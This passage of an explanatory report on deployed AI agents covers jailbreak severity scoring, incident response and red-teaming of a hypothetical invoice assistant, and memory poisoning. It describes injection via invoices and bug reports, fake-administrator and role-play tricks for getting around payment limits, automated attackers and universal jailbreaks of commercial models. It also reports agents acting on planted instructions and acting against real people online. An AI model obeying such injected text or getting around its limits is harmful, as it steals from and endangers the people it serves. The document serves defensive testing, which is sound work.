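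| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full score if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense or special access; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Combining the scores | The sum sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower | The first two axes measure severity and the other two likelihood; the sum gives a rating from low to critical |

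Capability gain counts for most in both frameworks. If a jailbreak adds no capability, Anthropic's reviewers stop there and rate it CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. In the Forum's framework, according to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other factors.

Anthropic separates capability gain from ease of weaponization by the kind of expertise involved. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a professional hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If a jailbreak produces fifty supposed exploits and only two work, it scores lower on capability gain, because finding those two takes a professional's judgement.

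In a hypothetical case, a security consultant spends three months and a great deal of computing time finding a prompt that gets a coding model to write a working attack on one flaw in one brand of patient-records software. No other tool can write this attack. The prompt works first time for anyone who pastes it in, and she tells only the developer about it.

In the Forum's framework, she would score it 3 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. That totals 6 out of 12, though the floor set by capability gain may raise the final rating. On Anthropic's scale, it scores 4 for capability gain, full marks for weaponization and 0 on the other axes, which probably puts it somewhere in the middle. But Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level when a single output is serious enough by itself. Its example is a new critical flaw in widely used software,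 even if the technique behind it is narrow. If many hospitals use this software, reviewers should raise the level.

Suppose somebody leaks the prompt to an online forum. Ease of discovery goes from 0 to 3 and the Forum's total from 6 to 9, although the model hasn't changed. An organisation that has already rated the jailbreak has to rate it again after the leak.

Expected harm comes from multiplying damage by likelihood, but adding scores for the two works if the points are logarithmic, so that each extra point stands for several times more. Adding points is then the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*. Anthropic intends something like this for its levels, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But no one has measured whether moving from 1 to 2 on breadth multiplies the danger by the same factor as moving from 1 to 2 on discoverability.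 The totals are good for deciding which of two reports to open first, but it would be a mistake to read a 9 as 50% worse than a 6.

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain is measured against what attackers already have, so the same jailbreak can score lower later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

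The Amazon report would presumably score at or near zero too, given what Haiku 4.5 could do. That is a reasonable result, but Anthropic designed the test while arguing that the report was minor. Resilient Cyber raises the general problem, which is that a scheme run by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble being believed, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. (Its writer helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI, so he or she has a stake in this as well.)

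When the baseline moves, the most careless developer helps to set it for everyone. Tom's Hardware explains the Forum's zero with the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Jailbreaking a model to do this gains an attacker little, because he can buy the service on the black market or use a model with weaker safeguards. If an attacker can get a certain kind of help from Grok 4.5 with a $58 search, a Fable 5 jailbreak that provides the same help scores low, even though the danger to the people he attacks is just as great.

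This is a sensible way for a developer to set priorities, since fixing Fable 5 alone wouldn't take much away from the attacker, but it is a poor way to judge how safe anyone is. Safety frameworks at the leading companies instead use thresholds, which Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes as triggering extra safeguards when a model could enable serious harm without them. A jailbreak's score can fall to zero while the model stays well above such a threshold.

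### What the ratings miss for an agent

Go back to the employee who talks the invoice assistant out of its £10,000 limit. He has learned nothing about hacking, so the capability gain is zero and his trick is CJS-0. The Forum's framework also gives it zero. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover it either, because they leave out fraud, scams and general financial crime, some of which other classifiers handle. (Attacks on payment networks and clearing systems are in scope, but a payment that goes through normally to the wrong person is not.)

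Both organisations acknowledge this. They built their schemes for cyber capability, and the Forum says that a finding that scores zero should be handled under a platform's usual policies and ordinary security ratings. The risk is that a busy company will see "informational" and close the ticket.

Capability gain would work well enough as a measure of severity for the assistant if the schemes counted access to the company's money, which the thief can't get elsewhere, as well as hacking skill.

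The Resilient Cyber newsletter's main criticism is that a rating should account for what the model can reach and do in a particular deployment. Kumari reports that Microsoft takes the same view and would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, and not by the technique alone.

Software security has already run into the limits of severity ratings. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates each software flaw from 0 to 10. The ratings give organisations a useful common language, but the basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much the affected machine matters. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal deadlines for fixing flaws on the score,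 in favour of a method that takes more account of context. Resilient Cyber also predicts that most organisations won't do the extra work of adding their own context to a jailbreak rating, because most never did it for CVSS.

SC Media's *Stop patching by score* suggests asking, for each flaw, what the attacker needs before he starts and what authority he has when he finishes. Its example is a pair of Cisco flaws. One gave an outsider a powerful local account, and the other turned that account into complete control of the device. The second flaw's score of 7.2 was accurate, but it didn't show defenders that the flaw was the last step of a break-in.

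The invoice assistant has a pair like that. Saving a supplier's new bank details is harmless by itself, and so is paying a supplier at the details on file. Together they pay the thief every month. Asking about authority also puts the company's problems in a sensible order:

| | What the attacker needs | What he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's role-play | A job at the company and access to the assistant | Payments above £10,000, up to whatever limit the payment tool enforces |
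| The thief's email | The address of the accounts mailbox | Payments to his own account, this month and later ones |
| A rude limerick from the assistant | Access to the assistant | A rude limerick |

The email comes first, because anyone in the world can send one. On the CJS scale, all of them are level 0.

### A response sequence for the company that runs the agent

Suppose the finance director finds a £14,000 payment that no manager approved, and the logs contain the role-play. A sound response is to reproduce the failure, rate it, contain it, repair it, retest, and notify the people who need to know, though not always in that order. When an agent can still spend money, containment should start within minutes, on suspicion. Anthropic begins its first countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed their severity. A developer whose model serves millions of people has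 good reason to wait for that, because a false alarm affects all of them, whereas a company with one assistant would only have to pay suppliers by hand for a day.

The company can contain the jailbreak by removing only the dangerous ability. It can switch off the payment tool and let the assistant keep reading invoices. It should also hold any queued payments and suspend the employee's access. If an outsider's email had caused the jailbreak, the company would also need to freeze the assistant's memory.

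To reproduce the failure, staff need the exact model version and a copy of the system prompt, the conversation, the tool results and anything retrieved from memory. They can then run the same input on a copy of the assistant with a dummy payment tool. They have to run it many times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If a trick fails twenty times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a trick with that success rate would fail all twenty times about 5 per cent of the time. Failing to reproduce the problem is therefore weak grounds for closing a report when the payment appears in the logs.

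It is also worth running the input on other models, as Anthropic did. If the assistant fails on all of them, switching suppliers won't help, and the company is probably letting the assistant do too much.

To rate the jailbreak, the company can use the questions about authority and also ask how much it has already lost and whether anybody else knows the trick. A CJS or Forum rating from the developer is useful extra information if the assistant can also write code or reach the company's network, but it hardly matters otherwise.

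A deployer has more options than a developer for fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic could only make its model and classifiers better at refusing, which also blocked some honest requests. The company can move the £10,000 limit into the payment software, where a role-play prompt can't override it. If it also adds a filter, it should count the genuine invoices that the filter stops.

Filters can be worth having. Kumari cites an Anthropic test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts in which classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, though that is still high for someone guarding a bank account.

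When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, so an agent built on Fable 5 may switch models halfway through a job. A company that tested its assistant only on Fable 5 doesn't know how Opus 4.8 treats a hidden line in an invoice. Companies also have reason to plan for losing a model altogether. On June 12, those that had moved their work to Fable 5 in its first three days lost it without notice because of a jailbreak they had nothing to do with.

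Retesting has to include reworded versions of the trick, as well as a normal day's invoices to check that the assistant can still do its job.

The company should tell its bank first, without waiting for anyone to reproduce the jailbreak, because there may still be time to stop the payment. In the case of the thief's email, it should also tell the real supplier, because the thief has probably sent the same message to the supplier's other customers. It should then tell the developer if the model's own safeguards failed. Anthropic now has staff watching its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme on the HackerOne platform for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. An employee's way around a payment limit isn't a cyber jailbreak in that sense and also falls outside most bug bounties, so the company may have to send its report to an ordinary support address.

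## How can a system be tested after release?

Retesting after an incident shows only whether one trick still works. The next attacker will probably try a different one, and the assistant itself may have changed by then. So the company has to keep attacking its own system, which security teams call red-teaming, for as long as it uses the system.

### Why earlier results expire

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the August update, reports both versions' scores on a test of refusing harmful cybersecurity requests. The score rose from 98.1 to 99.9 per cent on examples from real traffic and fell from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent on synthetic examples. These changes are small, but a company that tested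 "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July could not have predicted either, and it could not tell from the name alone which version it was running.

A new model can also perform worse on safety tests than the one it replaces. OpenAI tests its models in simulated conversations about self-harm with a deliberately difficult user. GPT-5.5 Instant stayed within policy in 85 per cent of its messages after its May update and 97 per cent after its June update. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it in ChatGPT in August, did so in 90 per cent. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant, though it saw no matching rise in bad answers when it tried the model online.

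The deployer makes changes too. Someone at the invoice company shortens the system prompt and deletes the sentence telling the assistant to ignore instructions in attachments. A month later, someone else connects the assistant to the office calendar, so a stranger can now send it instructions in a meeting invitation. The developer's safety scores stay the same after both changes because the model hasn't changed.

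Attacks also become public. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker independently found the forged-reasoning trick that Ye and colleagues had published. Any test suite written before then probably lacked that trick, so a perfect score on it would not show that a system could resist the trick.

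### The testing loop

Testing starts with a list of who could attack the system and what they might want. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, made such a list for an assistant that fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub. They separated outsiders, who can only file a bug report, from owners, who can change the code, and listed what each might want, such as getting the assistant to hide a flaw in a fix or obtaining someone else's private code.

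For the invoice assistant, the list would include an outsider who wants a payment or wants his bank details stored in the assistant's memory, and an employee who wants to get past the £10,000 limit. It should probably also include a genuine supplier who wants to know what its competitors charge. Without a list like this, testers tend to collect outputs that are easy to get but don't matter much, such as rude poems.

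The next step is to build a library of known attacks. FAR.AI built the library for its *AI Security Leaderboard* from 67 components. Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, for instance as a gap to fill in a fictitious manual. The others strengthen the attack by adding a persona, putting the text into a code or an image, or following up after the first answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI mostly rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact wording of well-known prompts but the underlying idea often still works. The invoice company can do the same on a small scale by sending its assistant white text, instructions inside a scanned receipt, forged reasoning and a fake email thread in which the finance director has already agreed.

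A library contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so the loop also needs an attacker that adapts. This can be another language model, which writes an email, sees what the assistant does with it, and rewrites it. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that made the same number in sequence and learned from each. The one that learned succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Published defences have often failed against adaptive attackers, so a test without one is likely to make the system look more secure than it is.

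An automated attacker will cheat unless it has to follow rules. OpenAI's attacker is allowed to change one web page, file or email that the target reads, but not the target's standing instructions, which a real outsider couldn't change. An attack that breaks the rules scores zero.

When an attack works, the testers save it as a permanent test, along with a few rewordings and everything needed to reproduce it. They rerun the whole collection whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a permission. They should also rerun it on a fixed schedule, because the developer may change something without telling them. Cisco (2026) recommends blocking a deployment when results get worse on the most important types of attack. Every run should also include the normal day's invoices.

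Passing the stored tests shows only that old failures haven't come back. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that human competitors wrote for a 2025 prompt-injection contest. When OpenAI's automated attacker wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, some worked, though fewer than 4 per cent.

### Judging the outcome at four levels

Suppose the testers send the assistant a copy of the thief's email. It replies that it has queued £4,800 for the packaging supplier and ignored a suspicious line about new bank details. The payment order shows the supplier's real account. But the assistant has saved a note that the supplier is changing banks, and next month it acts on that note. A tester who read only the reply would have recorded that the defence worked.

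| Level | What the tester checks in the invoice assistant | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Whether the assistant reveals something it shouldn't, or misreports what it did | A person or a second model reads it |
| Tool call | Which tool it called, with which payee and amount | Software compares the log with the approved list |
| Memory state | What it added, changed or deleted | Software compares memory before and after; a fresh session then handles a genuine invoice |
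| Effect outside | Whether money, email or files actually moved | Software checks the test bank's ledger, the outbox and the network traffic |

The reply is the hardest level to judge automatically. FAR.AI used a small model to score each answer for compliance with the request, relevance and the amount of harmful detail. Five members of its red team then checked 600 answers by hand, and the automated verdicts matched theirs 89 per cent of the time. The automated judge wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of harmless answers, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks.

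Checking the tool-call and memory levels takes much less judgement, since a payee is either on the approved list or not. Testing memory requires the extra session because a harmless-looking note may do nothing until a later invoice causes the system to retrieve it. Benchmarks such as MemoryDojo test for this.

Testers should record both the tool calls a model makes and their outside effects, because one does not always reveal the other. If the model orders a payment to the thief and the payment software refuses it, the company has lost nothing, but the model has still failed, and the next tool may not have such a check. A permitted command can also have an effect that the log doesn't show. Eykholt and colleagues found that the GitHub assistant could run a permitted file-search command in a way that started a different program, so a log of its commands would have shown only approved ones.

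### Testing on a copy

The company should run most of these attacks on a copy of the assistant, like the one staff use to reproduce an incident, because successful attacks on the live assistant would send real payments. For regular testing, the copy also needs the live assistant's permissions, invented suppliers, a dummy bank that records payment orders, and a block on all outgoing network traffic except the connection to the model. The block is important because in one cyber evaluation by AISI, agents in 10 of 122 runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

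The testers reset the copy's memory and files after each run, because an earlier successful attack may otherwise be the real cause of a later failure. They skip the reset only when they are testing memory itself. They should also remove real names and passwords from the copy. This spring, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and found that the agent could name the organisation and infer who one of its human operators was.

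A test copy always differs from the live system somewhere. The dummy bank may accept an order that the real one would question, or the live mailbox may have a spam filter that stops half of the test emails. It is therefore worth running a few final checks on the live system, using a one-pound payment to a tester's own account and letting someone in the accounts department know about it.

### What the numbers can show

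If the thief's email works in 1 per cent of attempts, a hundred independent emails give him a 63 per cent chance of at least one payment, by the same formula as before. Testers have the opposite problem, because they see the results and have to infer the rate. Say they make 300 attempts and none succeeds. As with the twenty failed attempts to reproduce a trick, the upper bound is the highest rate *p* at which such a run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

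(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

That gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

After 300 clean tests, the company still can't rule out that attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, and at that rate a thief who sends a hundred emails will probably get paid.

| Test attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
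|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The table gives the worst case that the tests don't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. But it shows why a deployer wants thousands of automated attempts and still needs a payment limit. AISI has released a tool that helps reduce the cost of testing by running more tests where results are uncertain and stopping once they have settled.

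A judge that misses successful attacks raises the upper bound on the attack success rate. If it misses 23.6 per cent of them, as FAR.AI's did, 300 tests with no detected successes only support an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent. Comparing two versions is harder. If 3 attacks in 300 worked last month and 9 in 300 work today, the rate appears to have tripled, but a difference that size could easily be chance, so it makes sense to run more tests before raising an alarm or releasing the new version.

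These figures apply only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. If all 300 emails were rewordings of the same white-text trick, the 1 per cent bound applies to that trick, and the testers have learned nothing about forged reasoning or a doctored receipt. Sending 30,000 rewordings would tighten the bound, but it would still cover only that trick. The 63 per cent figure has the same limit, because it assumes that the thief draws his attempts from the same pool as the testers, which a skilled thief won't do.

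### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 results show how much the pool of attacks matters. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from the library, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice without tailoring them to any particular model.

FAR.AI tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated their harmful purpose openly. Testing every attack on every request across four models would have taken over two million conversations, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on 12 of 24 new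 ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the field and counted as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 54.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
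| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal, with a statistical margin of 5 to 8 per cent, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's attacks. The margin was correct for random attacks but did not predict the expert's success rate. The expert seems to have found few new weaknesses, because the expert's attacks nearly always did best in the same fields as the random ones. This suggests that random search is decent at finding the fields where a model is weak but poor at measuring the extent of the weakness.

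The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a market price. The cost in a single field can also be much lower than the average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok at $24 in the field of cyberattacks.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but after a thousand random attacks without a success, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. In a space of 100 million combinations, that could mean 300,000 working jailbreaks, if the attacks were sampled evenly. A zero in biology is also weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, because the automated judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology and 11 per cent in cyber. An attack could therefore do fairly well on the biology requests and still fall short of 54.

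FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target, because they cost too much to run across so many combinations. The excluded methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Every test was a chat with a prompt and sometimes a scripted follow-up, and none of the models had tools.

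### How AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI reached a different result on one of the two models that had held up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each one. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it, and did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability.

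The two results are compatible because AISI had help that FAR.AI did not. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its safety policy and let it read the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. AISI also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker sees only a refusal and has to guess what caused it. FAR.AI's attacks would not have changed in response to such help even if it had been available.

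FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol later than AISI did, in the week of July 13. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. Some of those jailbreaks may therefore have stopped working before FAR.AI's tests, although AISI told OpenAI to expect similar ones.

OpenAI missed the jailbreaks AISI found, even though it had a better view of its own safeguards than AISI had with inside access. OpenAI's automated search used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. With the best universal jailbreak from that search, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when blocking was switched off, almost the same as without a jailbreak. It solved 10 per cent with blocking on, and none after further repairs. Four private red-teaming firms also spent over a month on the system. AISI found more jailbreaks after this testing or at about the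 same time.

FAR.AI's test is good evidence that Grok is the better target for an attacker with a few hundred dollars and public techniques. AISI's test is better evidence about a skilled and patient attacker, though such a person would need longer than AISI did, and nobody has measured how much longer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) used the time needed to break a model as a measure in its own right. For some models, that time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

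Neither test involved a hidden line in an invoice. A company can use the two tests to choose between models, but it has to find out for itself how its assistant handles company email.

### How OpenAI attacks its own agents

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is the most detailed public example of a company testing its own products this way. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing time as OpenAI uses for the equivalent training stage of a main model. GPT-Red practises on everyday tasks such as web browsing, email and coding. When it attacks a browser agent, which works from pictures of the screen, it can change a limited part of a page, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments.

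Each practice round begins with a task for the agent and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the agent. It can often read everything the agent did in response, and it edits the attack and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts. In training, OpenAI rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, and rewards the agent for resisting the attack and for finishing the original task.

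Early in the project, GPT-Red trained against a single target and tended to settle on one style of attack. Training against several targets led it to look for weaknesses specific to each. In one run with nine targets, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others. This is another reason for deployers not to assume that old test results still apply when they switch models.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reused the scenarios from the 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write its attack without testing it, and better when it could try attacks out first. GPT-Red beat both by a wide margin. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

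They then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The success rate of under 4 per cent was measured without a product's other protections, so the rate for a finished product should be lower. But when they tested GPT-5.6 on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar settings that they had kept out of its training, its resistance rate ranged from just over half to 89 per cent across tests. The low end of that range matters most for an agent with a payment tool.

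The system in their tests most like an invoice assistant was a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs it, chatting with customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack included fake data that identified the sender as a trusted administrator, and would presumably have failed if the agent's software had checked the sender's Slack account instead of relying on the message.

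A small company can't train its own GPT-Red, but it can ask an ordinary model to attack a copy of its assistant and show the model the results of each attempt. With this method, GPT-5.5 outperformed the human red-teamers. Some commercial models may refuse to help. FAR.AI used open models even to rate its harmful requests, because commercial models often refused.

### Penetration tests of two agents

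Attacking only the model leaves most of the surrounding system untested. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a product by any route they can find, including its ordinary software. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests on two commercial agents whose code isn't public. For one agent, the developers gave them the code and a diagram of the infrastructure, much as OpenAI gave AISI a view of its safeguards. The team thinks a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information without that access.

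The first product was the GitHub assistant, which investigates a bug report and proposes a fix after an owner of the code tags the report. The team hid instructions inside an empty web link in a bug report. The link was invisible on the page the owner saw, but the assistant read the raw text. The developers had treated the owner's tag as the safety check, arguing that anyone who adds it is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but owners could hardly consent to instructions they couldn't see.

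From there the team used the permitted commands to start its own programs on the machine where the assistant ran, and connected that machine to an outside server. The team could then reach storage holding copies of other repositories that used the service. Anyone able to file a bug report could have started the attack if an owner then tagged the report.

The assistant also helped attackers by answering failed attempts with detailed comments. Anyone could install it, so attackers could practise on their own repository and move to a valuable one once the attack worked. The invoice company should check whether its assistant also explains failures in detail. A reply such as "I couldn't pay this because the account isn't on the approved list" would help a thief as much as a supplier.

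The second product let customers build their own agents, and one of its tools ran Python code. When the team asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model warned that this might be unsafe but ran it anyway. A second tool let customers write new functions and had a debugging page that ran them without involving the model. Jailbreak testing would not have found that problem, because there was no refusal to get around.

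Inside, the team found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also found that files from one run stayed in storage during later runs, so one customer might have been able to read what another customer's agent had left behind.

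## How does a malicious instruction survive in memory from one session to the next?

Persistent memory is designed to outlast a session, unlike the files that IBM's testers found in the second product, which remained by accident. An attacker who gets one false sentence into memory may therefore never need to attack again. The harm that sentence does later depends partly on the model and partly on the software that stores and retrieves it.

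### Write, store, retrieve

An agent's memory works in three steps: writing, storage and retrieval. In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model writes a memory by calling a tool during the conversation. In others, a second model, the memory manager, reviews the session and decides what to keep. The software then stores the result, perhaps as a line in a text file or a database entry. Before the next session, it retrieves some of these memories and puts them in the model's context with the new request.

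Many systems retrieve memories by meaning. They convert every memory and every new request into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and return the few memories whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

When the packaging supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, the saved preference to pay the thief's account closely matches it. The preference is now one short line among the company's own records, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) states that current systems have no robust way to track a stored entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has altered it.

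### What different designs keep

The simplest memory is a text file that the agent can open and search, like the one in the open-source agent OpenClaw. For their MemoryDojo benchmark, Yang and colleagues compared five open-source systems with more elaborate memory, and the false bank details would fare differently in each.

| Design | What it stores | What the next session gets | What happens to the false bank details |
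|---|---|---|---|
| Text file (OpenClaw) | Notes | Whatever the agent finds if it searches | They do nothing until the agent looks |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short facts that a model picks out of the session | Up to 20 matching facts | They may never get in, if the model doesn't pick them out |
| Linked notes (A-MEM) | A note for each session, with links to related notes | Five notes, including linked neighbours | They survive nearly whole and can come back through a neighbouring note |
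| Graph (Graphiti) | The full session, plus a network of people, companies and relations between them | Ten relations, without the full session | They stay in the store but may be missing from what comes back |
| Core block (Letta) | Past conversations, an archive and a short core block | Search results, plus the core block every time | If they reach the core block, the model sees them in every session |
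| Facts with their sources (Memora) | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | Matching facts and some of the linked sessions | A harmless fact can bring them along |

In one banking test, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but the relations it returned did not include it. In another test, Memora did return the attacker's text. Its search found twelve facts, none of them planted, but it then added seven full sessions linked to those facts, one of which contained the text. In the invoice assistant, a true note about the packaging supplier's discount could bring back the whole session in which the thief's email arrived.

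### How false entries get in

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory, and nine weaknesses that let an outsider use those channels. They assume the outsider has no direct access to the memory or the system prompt, and can only put text somewhere the agent will read it.

| Channel | How the false bank details get in | Weaknesses behind it |
|---|---|---|
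| An explicit instruction to remember something | The hidden line asks the assistant to save them | The model can't reliably tell instructions from data |
| A standing rule in the system prompt, such as saving useful facts about suppliers | The email states the change as a fact, and the model judges it useful | The rule is vague; the model loses track of which source a fact came from |
| Compaction, when the agent condenses a long history into a summary | The summary includes them among genuine facts | The summarising prompt doesn't separate trusted sources from untrusted ones; the model loses track of sources; outside text can affect when compaction happens |
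| Turning a finished task into a reusable procedure | After paying the thief once, the agent saves the steps as its way of paying this supplier | Nobody checks a new procedure; the agent refines it with use and builds later steps around the bad one |

The remaining two weaknesses affect the first three channels. Text from every source shares one context, and once the model decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is stored.

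The standing rule is probably the hardest channel to defend. A filter has some chance of noticing a command to remember something, because such a command looks odd in an invoice, but the company wants its assistant to save a sentence saying that a supplier has changed banks.

To measure this, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases. In each one, the agent does an ordinary task and reads a planted text containing a malicious instruction. A judge model checks whether the instruction reached the memory store. If it did, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's behaviour reflects the instruction. They tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

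The planted instruction reached OpenClaw's memory in 34 per cent of cases and HERMES's in 67 per cent. Of the stored instructions, 17 per cent affected the later session in OpenClaw and 65 per cent in HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the agents themselves. HERMES saves more readily, and it condenses its memory once it passes 2,200 characters, about a page of text. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve its memory.

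The gap is widest for false statements that read like ordinary facts, which is the kind of text the invoice thief would use. OpenClaw saved 8.3 per cent of these and later acted on 5.9 per cent of those it had saved, so about one attempt in 200 succeeded. HERMES saved 64.5 per cent and acted on 42.1 per cent of those, so about 27 attempts in 100 succeeded.

These numbers come from a single model, and other models may be more or less susceptible. In the email, Slack and web-browsing tests, the agent received the planted text in a labelled block instead of fetching it with a tool, so the figures for a live mailbox could differ.

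### One poisoned result, 155 sequences

MPBench covers one later session, but an invoice assistant will run hundreds. MemoryDojo runs an agent through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task in its own session. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one area (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

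In the main tests, the attacker adds one piece of text to one tool result in the first session and does nothing more. The attacker's goals are deliberately mundane, such as making the agent transfer $10 to a particular account in the banking tests. Yang and colleagues ran the 93 single-area sequences with a plain version of the planted text, and again with a version that another model had reworded to suit the memory system. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

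The results are below, in per cent, with the plain text first and the reworded text second.

| Memory system | Text reached the store | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on it, once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 / 98 | 90 / 93 | 23 / 47 | 21 / 44 | 46 / 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 / 100 | 33 / 31 | 23 / 30 | 8 / 9 | 25 / 30 |
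| Letta | 99 / 96 | 65 / 72 | 24 / 64 | 15 / 46 | 17 / 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 / 77 | 57 / 72 | 14 / 29 | 8 / 21 | 15 / 40 |
| Memora | 98 / 99 | 86 / 93 | 24 / 32 | 20 / 30 | 39 / 67 |

(The first two columns count partial and reworded versions of the text as well as exact copies.)

The planted text can only affect a later task if the software has retrieved it for that task. So the share of later tasks affected is a product:

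later tasks affected = retrieval rate × rate of acting once retrieved

Graphiti's unrounded figures for the plain text are 33.43 and 23.21 per cent. Their product is 7.76 per cent, which rounds to the 8 per cent in the table. Mem0's unrounded figures are 56.70 and 13.93 per cent, and their product is 7.90 per cent.

Graphiti and Mem0 therefore look equally safe against the plain text, but for different reasons. Graphiti seldom shows the model the text, while Mem0 does so in more than half of later tasks but the model mostly ignores it. Mem0's protection is weaker because an attacker can reword the text. With the reworded text, the share of tasks affected rose from 8 to 21 per cent in Mem0 and only from 8 to 9 per cent in Graphiti.

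In the table, the plain text affected 15 per cent of later tasks and 17 per cent of sequences in Letta. Because these figures are so close, the text must have affected nearly every later task in the sequences where it had any effect, as one would expect from a core block that the software always loads. In A-MEM, it affected far more sequences, but only occasional tasks in each.

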